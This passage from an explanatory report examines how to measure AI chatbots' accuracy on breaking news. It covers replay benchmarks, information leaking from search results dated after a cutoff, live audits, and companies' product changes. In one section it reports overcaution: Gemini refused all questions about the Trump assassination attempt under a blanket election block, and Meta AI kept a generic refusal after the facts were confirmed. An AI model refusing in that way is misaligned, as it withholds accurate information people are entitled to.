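Defenders of fixed-content tests can also point out that an archive can reproduce the confusion of a developing story if it records when each item appeared. To replay the Eastholm fire, an evaluator would collect every post, alert and article about it, each with its exact time. The evaluator would set the clock to 9:50, let the system search only items that existed by then and ask what caused the fire. "Not yet known" would count as correct. The evaluator would then ask again at 10:20, 11:00 and noon, marking each answer against the record at that moment. With enough stories, this would give a separate error rate for each state of the record, which the formula requires.

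Researchers have been building parts of such a test for over a decade. *Temporal Summarization 2013*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a shared research task for systems that monitor an event over time. *DQNC2S* (2024) addresses a later task called CrisisFACTS, in which systems write daily summaries of eight past wildfires, hurricanes and floods from timestamped posts and news. The Hurricane Florence archive has 180,286 texts covering 15 days.

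The most elaborate recent replays test forecasting, but they also have to keep the AI from seeing later information. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents an offline archive of 7.36 million news articles and moved them through the first three months of 2026 one day at a time. Each day the agents could read that day's news and revise their predictions on 330 questions, but they could not access the live web or later articles.

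Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, set the clock to 1 July 2026 and asked agents 287 questions about what would happen next. Their system logs every search an agent makes and every page it opens, so they could trace bad forecasts to their causes. Some agents trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, and others followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong. Either mistake would be just as damaging in an answer about breaking news.

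A replay that advances one day at a time is too slow for a story like the Eastholm fire, which changes several times in a morning. An hourly replay would need successive versions of the same page, including headlines that editors later corrected, as well as posts that users later deleted. Newsrooms presumably have records of their alerts, X has its posts, and Google has copies of many web pages, so these organisations could build a better replay than outside researchers can.

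An AI-written news story can also change what people post next, as Grok's false story about missiles probably did. No recording can reproduce this effect, because the posts in a replay stay the same whatever the system writes. Goel and colleagues chose forecasting partly because an agent's predictions cannot change the events it predicts.

### Where replays leak

A replay fails if the system can see what happened later, and limiting an ordinary search engine's results by date does not reliably prevent this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested date limits on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. They limited Google to pages from before each question opened, and an AI model examined 38,879 results for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after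 the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%.

The later information got through in four ways:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Newer material around an old article.** A 2016 article had a list of related stories, one of which reported a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
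- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of the conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether one would start by 2024.

These leaks make a system look better than it is. El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On 93 questions, a model scored 0.24 with pages free of later information and 0.11 with pages containing strong clues. In a replay of the Eastholm fire, the newspaper's 10:20 article might now carry its original date but a corrected headline, and the system would get credit for avoiding an error that was no longer in the article. Xu, Jin and colleagues used date-limited Google searches to collect evidence for *LiveFact*, so some of their early evidence may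 have this flaw.

Search rankings can leak information about later events even when the pages themselves predate those events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018. Pages about the city's virology institute featured prominently, although the institute became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The ranking apparently reflected interest that developed after the cutoff date.

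A frozen archive with its own search program avoids most of these problems but lacks pages that nobody saved. Wang and colleagues therefore combined an archive of about 20 million news pages with live web results screened by an AI reviewer. The reviewer received only the page, without the question or answer, and withheld 16% of the 302,561 pages it examined. When the researchers repeated 3,087 of these reviews with more computing effort, they found that the reviewer had passed 14 pages that revealed later information.

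*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of protection: a date filter, an AI model that looks for leaks, date limits on other tools and a block on sites that give the answers. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), the filter is given the correct answer when it screens pages. Wang and colleagues object that such a filter can hide legitimate evidence because it points to the correct answer. They cite a case in which the filter withheld an accurate prediction of an award nomination, even though the prediction was published two days before the announcement.

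Training data is another source of leaks. A model trained in 2026 was probably trained on reports of Mangione's court appearances, so it might summarise the 2024 alert correctly only because those reports show he is alive. Evaluators can avoid this by using events from after the training cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues warn that the cutoff dates companies publish are unreliable. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023. When the researchers told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the date of a presidential meeting in mid-November, though this may have been a guess. A model's release date is a safer limit, but a company testing a model before release can use only events since training ended. Each new generation of models also makes the old replays unusable, so evaluators have to keep building new ones.

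### What the high scores on live tests measure

Live tests avoid most of these leaks because information about future events does not exist yet. In the BBC test by Suzgun and colleagues, four of the six chatbots scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions. This is good evidence that chatbots can handle some new information. It also means that a recent event can belong in the settled row of the formula's table once a reliable outlet has reported the facts.

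But this test and LiveNewsBench, by Zhang and colleagues, both rely on published reports, so they provide little evidence about the other two rows. Suzgun and colleagues call their setting a best case because search engines index the BBC so prominently. A system could score well on both tests and still have a high error rate at 9:50 in Eastholm.

*Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) introduced a set of 3,487 news articles from June 2024 to September 2025 about fast-moving events that still had little supporting evidence. Many of those events must have extensive coverage now, so a tester using the set on a chatbot that can search the web has to hide the later pages. The test then becomes a replay, with all the risks of later information leaking in.

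A company could run a live test on an unreleased model during its last weeks of development, which would give it some warning of errors on breaking news before the public saw the product. However, those weeks might include no major story, or a single war might dominate them. As Wang and colleagues point out, scores from different periods are also hard to compare because the questions differ. The company might therefore not know whether its new model had improved or the questions had become easier.

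### Mistakes that people make

People get breaking news wrong too. In 2013, before chatbots answered questions about the news, NIST observed that little relevant material exists immediately after an event, and that what appears a few hours later is often inaccurate or repetitive. In the Eastholm example, the first report of two deaths came from a newspaper. A chatbot that repeats a respected outlet's mistake arguably does no worse than a careful reader would.

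This is a fair objection to judging AI systems against perfect accuracy, but it does not show that a fixed-content test score obtained before release predicts the error rate afterwards. If people are also less accurate when the facts are unsettled, that is another reason to expect scores on settled questions to overstate accuracy on breaking news.

The comparison with people also depends on the task. In Apple's best-known errors, the journalists' alerts were apparently right and the summaries introduced the mistakes. A reporter covering a fire can call the fire service or wait before publishing, while most chatbots answer within seconds from whatever they can find. But a chatbot can read several outlets in different languages in the time it takes a person to open one article.

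A replay could supply the human comparison that the BBC test lacked. An evaluator could give journalists, ordinary readers and chatbots the same Eastholm material at 9:50, ask them all what caused the fire and count how many in each group said it was too early to tell.

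## What happened when companies changed the products

Companies have often changed their products after a public error. If the errors stop when a company removes a suspected cause, that is some evidence that it was responsible. But checking this requires error counts from before and after the change, and companies have published almost none.

Apple suspended its news summaries in January 2025. This stopped the false summaries, but users also lost the accurate ones. Google and Meta tried narrower changes.

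### Keeping search overviews off the news

Google made more than a dozen technical changes after its AI Overviews advised people to eat rocks, and listed some of them in its post *AI Overviews* at the end of May 2024. It limited satire and humour, cut back on forum posts that could give misleading advice, and improved its detection of nonsensical questions. Google also described an existing policy of aiming not to show overviews for hard news (reports on current events such as politics and war), where "freshness and factuality are important".

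Limiting satire can prevent only errors that begin with satire, while withholding overviews from hard news can prevent errors of every kind, including unforeseen ones. But withholding overviews also removes correct answers, and it works only if Google recognises that a search is about news, which may be difficult when the first few people search for an event.

In the same post, Google gave two measures of its overviews, but neither compares them before and after the changes. It said overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the web page extracts it shows above its links, but did not say how accurate those were. It also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique searches with an overview. That count covers harmful or obscene material, so an overview with the wrong death toll would probably not be counted.

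Outsiders can at least check how often overviews appear on news searches. Much of the data comes from NewzDash, a company that sells search-tracking tools to publishers. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s AI Overviews Appear In 3.9% Of Trending News Searches, Study Finds* covers the company's first study, and its founder, Shehata, published a second, *The NewzDash 2025 Study* (2025). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) gives later figures. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes an Australian university project that examined more than 17,000 results pages.

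| Searches | Period | Share with an overview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trending news | 2024 | 3.9% | Search Engine Journal |
| Trending news, US | Mid-2025 | 3.47% | Shehata |
| Politics and political news, Australia | April–June 2025 | Nearly half | ADM+S Centre |
| Breaking news and major headlines | March 2026 | 5.38% | Search Engine Roundtable |
| National news | March 2026 | 14.40% | Search Engine Roundtable |
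| World news | March 2026 | 16.86% | Search Engine Roundtable |
| Trending searches on politics, US | March–April 2026 | 7.5% | Xu and colleagues |

The searches behind the Australian figure included long-running political issues and politicians' names, which Google may not treat as hard news, so the figure conflicts less with the others than it appears to. Some searches, most often about political figures, returned only a message that an overview was not available. Google did not tell users whether it had too little reliable information, had a technical fault or had decided not to answer.

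Overviews seem to have spread into the news. In mid-2025 NewzDash found them on 0.86% of national news searches and 0.31% of world news searches, far below the figures for March 2026, though it may have changed its selection of searches in between. Part of the rise reflects growth across all searches. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports that the analytics company Similarweb found overviews on about 43% of all searches in July 2026, up from about 15%. Google still appears to treat breaking news differently, since NewzDash found overviews on 60.51% of health searches in March.

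Shehata found that overviews were most likely to appear six to nine hours after a major event, when interest was fading. For a basketball game that began at 8 pm, searches peaked at about 10 pm and an overview appeared between 2 and 3 am. With a similar delay, an overview about the Eastholm fire would not have appeared until late afternoon, well after the newspaper's correction.

But Shehata found that overviews often appeared when there was little or no news coverage to show, including on developing topics. An overview is most likely to be based on a rumour in such a data void. Google's policy also did not prevent the overview that denied Hulk Hogan's death in July 2025, more than a year after the post.

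Google has since begun to combine overviews with press articles, as it announced in May 2026. In *Top Stories in AI Overviews*, Shehata (2026) examined US trending-news results that included Top Stories, Google's row of press articles. The row was inside the overview in 15.5% of these results. For breaking news and major headlines, the share was 11.19%, so at least that many of those results had an overview. Readers who see fresh headlines within an AI answer may notice that they contradict it, but Shehata did not measure accuracy.

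The hard-news policy also applies to only one of the Google products that use AI to write about the news. In Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, the AI-written headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" appeared above an article that reported the opposite, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Google said that such headlines were only titles for trending topics.

### A change in the middle of a study

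The best before-and-after comparison concerns elections and came about by accident. The US organisation States United was putting voters' questions to ChatGPT and Google when Google began replacing its overviews on election searches with lists of links, on or around 2 February 2026 (*AI and Elections*, 2026). The overviews returned on a few later dates, so Google may still have been adjusting the change.

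Before the change, Google's responses averaged 224.5 words and 3.7 links. Afterwards, the links-only responses contained nine words and an average of 9.6 links. The share that mentioned the state's official election website fell from 55.6% to zero.

That last drop makes the loss look larger than it was, because States United looked for mentions in the explanatory text. The new responses had none there, but they still contained an average of 1.6 links to state government sites. Voters could reach official information, though the responses didn't indicate which link to trust.

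The change brought no measurable gain in accuracy, because States United had found no factual errors in the overviews it collected just beforehand. In its first round, in September 2025, 6.9% of Google's responses had contained an error. The second round used more types of question and fewer states, so it is unclear how much Google had improved between the rounds. When the researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, it mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making money, but a model's answer is poor evidence of its maker's motives.

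### Refusing to answer

Companies can also block chatbots from answering questions on a whole subject. In March 2024 Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about that year's elections around the world, according to AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections* (2024). Four months later a gunman shot at Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, during a rally in Pennsylvania. The restriction also applied to questions about the shooting. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* quotes Gemini's reply: "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now."

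Because news of the shooting was still breaking, Meta programmed its chatbot, Meta AI, to give a generic response instead of answering questions about it. Kaplan (2024), in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, explained that there was at first an enormous amount of confusion and conflicting information, including claims that the shooting had never happened.

Despite the block, Meta AI still answered wrongly in what Kaplan, a Meta vice-president, called a small number of cases, sometimes denying that the shooting had taken place. Meta did not publish the number of cases or an estimate of how many false answers the block had prevented. It also left the block in place for too long. Refusing to answer can make sense in the first hour, but it becomes an error once newspapers have widely confirmed the story. Kaplan admitted that the company should have updated the responses sooner.

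Withholding answers and search suggestions also drew political criticism. Users who see neither can't tell whether the reason is caution or bias. PolitiFact reported that some of Trump's supporters accused Meta AI of hiding the assassination attempt and Google of manipulating its search results to help his opponent. Some of the anger was about Google's autocomplete, which did not suggest the shooting even when people typed most of the phrase. Google said its filters were meant to prevent searches that encouraged political violence, according to Fortune (2024).

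NewsGuard's audits showed that refusals later became rare. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that in a quick test in June 2026, Google's ordinary search still omitted AI text on elections, while Gemini and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, now answered election questions. Bernard also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals on certain political topics against their models when they measure political bias. A company that wants a good score therefore has a reason to make its chatbot answer.

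### Waiting for a second outlet

A less drastic policy would hold back a claim until two independent outlets had reported it. In Eastholm, this policy would hold back the bomb rumour at 9:50 and the newspaper's report of two deaths at 10:20. The fire service would contradict the newspaper's report before a second newsroom could confirm it.

The rule's effect depends on which sources count as independent. If the system counts the dozen pages that copied the newspaper as independent, it will report the false deaths within minutes. If it is very strict, it may treat two newsrooms that both quote the fire service as a single source and hold back a true statement. The rule would also suppress accurate investigative stories that only one outlet has.

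Waiting for a second outlet to confirm a report does the most harm when the news is urgent. Suppose smoke from a fire is toxic, and one local radio station reports at 10:20 that residents should close their windows. If no second outlet carries the warning until 10:50, the chatbot withholds it for the half hour when people most need it.

A simple calculation gives the terms of the trade. Let *p* be the share of first reports that are true, *s* the share of false ones that the rule stops, *H* the harm from repeating a false report and *D* the harm from delaying a true one. The rule does more good than harm if

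(1 − *p*) × *s* × *H* > *p* × *D*

Suppose that 90 of every 100 first reports are true, and that a second outlet confirms each of these after half an hour. A second outlet also repeats two of the ten false reports, so the rule stops the other eight. It prevents eight falsehoods but delays 90 true reports, which is worthwhile only if a falsehood does more than about 11 times as much harm as a delay. These numbers are invented, but the harm of a delay depends on the subject, so one threshold will not suit every subject. Waiting may well be worthwhile for reports of a celebrity's death, since few people need such news at once, but delaying an evacuation order could lead to deaths.

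A chatbot could instead answer immediately and name its source: "One radio station reports that residents should close their windows." This delivers the warning on time, but it works only if the model keeps the attribution and the reader notices it. No company appears to have published results for either approach, so outsiders don't know how the tradeoff works in practice.

### Choosing the sources

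The sources that Google's overviews now cite are consistent with its limits on forum posts. In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues found that 14.2% of the links in overviews led to social media and other sites with user-written material, compared with 41.4% of the links on the first page of results. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, while those on the first page averaged 0.65. But there is no matching measurement from before May 2024, so it is unclear how much of this difference the limits produced.

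Better sources would not fix every error, because an overview can misreport a credible page. The changes also did not filter out the *Cwmbran Life* hoax a year later.

For the US midterm elections of November 2026, companies supplied some facts directly to their AI products. OpenAI said in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would receive live vote counts from the Associated Press, a news agency, and voting rules from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles them with election officials. Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) announced similar data for Google's AI products.

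A vote count changes by the minute, like other breaking news, but one trusted organisation can supply it in a standard format. No such feed exists for the cause of a ferry terminal fire. The method works only after someone has established the answer, as with the fact-checks that DeVerna and colleagues gave to models.

An audit that October measured how many errors remained, but not how many the data feeds had prevented. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the audit, which covered 151,872 election answers from seven AI products. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report on the audit, says that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Errors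 in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

ChatGPT was wrong or outdated on about one voting question in ten, Copilot on one in four and Claude on one in three. The Democracy Works data may not explain ChatGPT's better score, because OpenAI did not announce that the data was live until 20 October, and the auditors may have collected many of the answers before then. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

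### Warnings and labels

A warning leaves the error in place, and the reader has to deal with it. Apple, X and Google use general warnings. Anthropic uses a more specific one. When people ask Claude about elections, a banner warns that Claude's information may be out of date and links to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. States United recommends such banners because they are separate from the generated text and remain useful when the answer is wrong.

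The October audit measured the accuracy of Claude's answers, which a banner cannot improve, so the high error rate does not show that the banner failed. A banner can only reduce the number of people who act on a wrong answer, and that depends on how many follow the link. Anthropic does not appear to have published that number.

There is little evidence on how readers respond to warnings. The closest is a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited by Xu and colleagues, which found that overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. The experiment did not test warnings, but it suggests that overviews discourage the checking that their warnings recommend.

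Any of these companies could easily run a direct test by showing a warning to a random half of users and comparing how often each half opened the source, especially when the summary was wrong. None appears to have published such a test.

### The publishers' opt-out

Many publishers also block the crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, but this has been difficult with Google. Shehata explains that blocking Google-Extended, a setting that covers some of Gemini's uses of a site, does not keep the site out of overviews. Blocking the main crawler can remove the site from search altogether. In June 2026 Google began letting some UK site owners test a control that excludes a site from AI features in search without affecting its ordinary ranking.

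An intervention by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, prompted this. In the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), publishers argue that they need control over how Google uses their work, partly to bargain over payment, and some complain of inaccurate attribution. Newspapers lose readers when people read an overview instead of visiting their sites, and may also lose trust if the overview misreports their stories.

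Google justifies keeping overviews on by saying that people find them useful. In May 2024 it said that users were more satisfied with their results, asked longer and more complex questions, and stayed longer on the pages they opened. But the experiment by Agarwal and Sen found no improvement in user-reported satisfaction. Google's argument about errors is stronger. It said that despite its tests before launch, there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Live use does reveal failures that fixed-content tests miss, and Google can then fix a whole class of them at once. But ordinary users are the first to see each failure, and they may believe it.

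A site that opts out will almost certainly disappear from any Top Stories row inside an overview, according to Shehata. Of the UK results with Top Stories, 17.46% had the row inside an overview.

A publisher's withdrawal could make answers more or less accurate. If the Eastholm newspaper had opted out, neither its mistaken report nor its correction would have reached the overview directly, but the dozen copies might have remained available. The BBC test suggests that other outlets can often supply the missing information a few hours later, but in the first hour there may be no other outlet covering the story. No published study seems to have compared answers before and after a publisher withdrew.

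### Monitoring after release

Google told the CMA that its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were an effective way to find systematic factual problems. The CMA agreed that the buttons gave Google useful information, but noted that publishers could not see the data. Outsiders have to rely on incident databases, which mostly record what the press has already noticed, and on their own audits.

Those audits can disagree widely, even on the same subject in the same year. States United found no factual errors in early 2026. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of election answers contained at least one factual error. The October audit's error rate for voting questions was 13.9%. The three tested different products with different questions, so they can't show whether accuracy rose or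 fell, or whether any safeguard worked. To show that, the same auditors would have to ask the same questions before and after a change.

Access to the companies' own records would help more. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, explains that it has made one of the first requests for such data under new EU rules. As an example of an error, the group cites an overview that still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office.

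Regulators and courts have so far dealt more with attribution and liability than with counting errors. In June 2026, the UK's CMA required Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, according to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). The CMA dropped a proposal that Google report measures of factuality, because Google's competitors would not have to, and rejected a special complaints process for misattributed content as too onerous. Google must still explain how it measures factuality. In Germany, a Munich court held in a preliminary ruling in June 2026 that Google was responsible for allegedly defamatory statements in an overview, according to eWeek's *Google AI and the End of Search as We Know It*. If the ruling stands, a person whom an overview falsely accuses could have a claim against Google, but most errors about breaking news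 are not defamatory.
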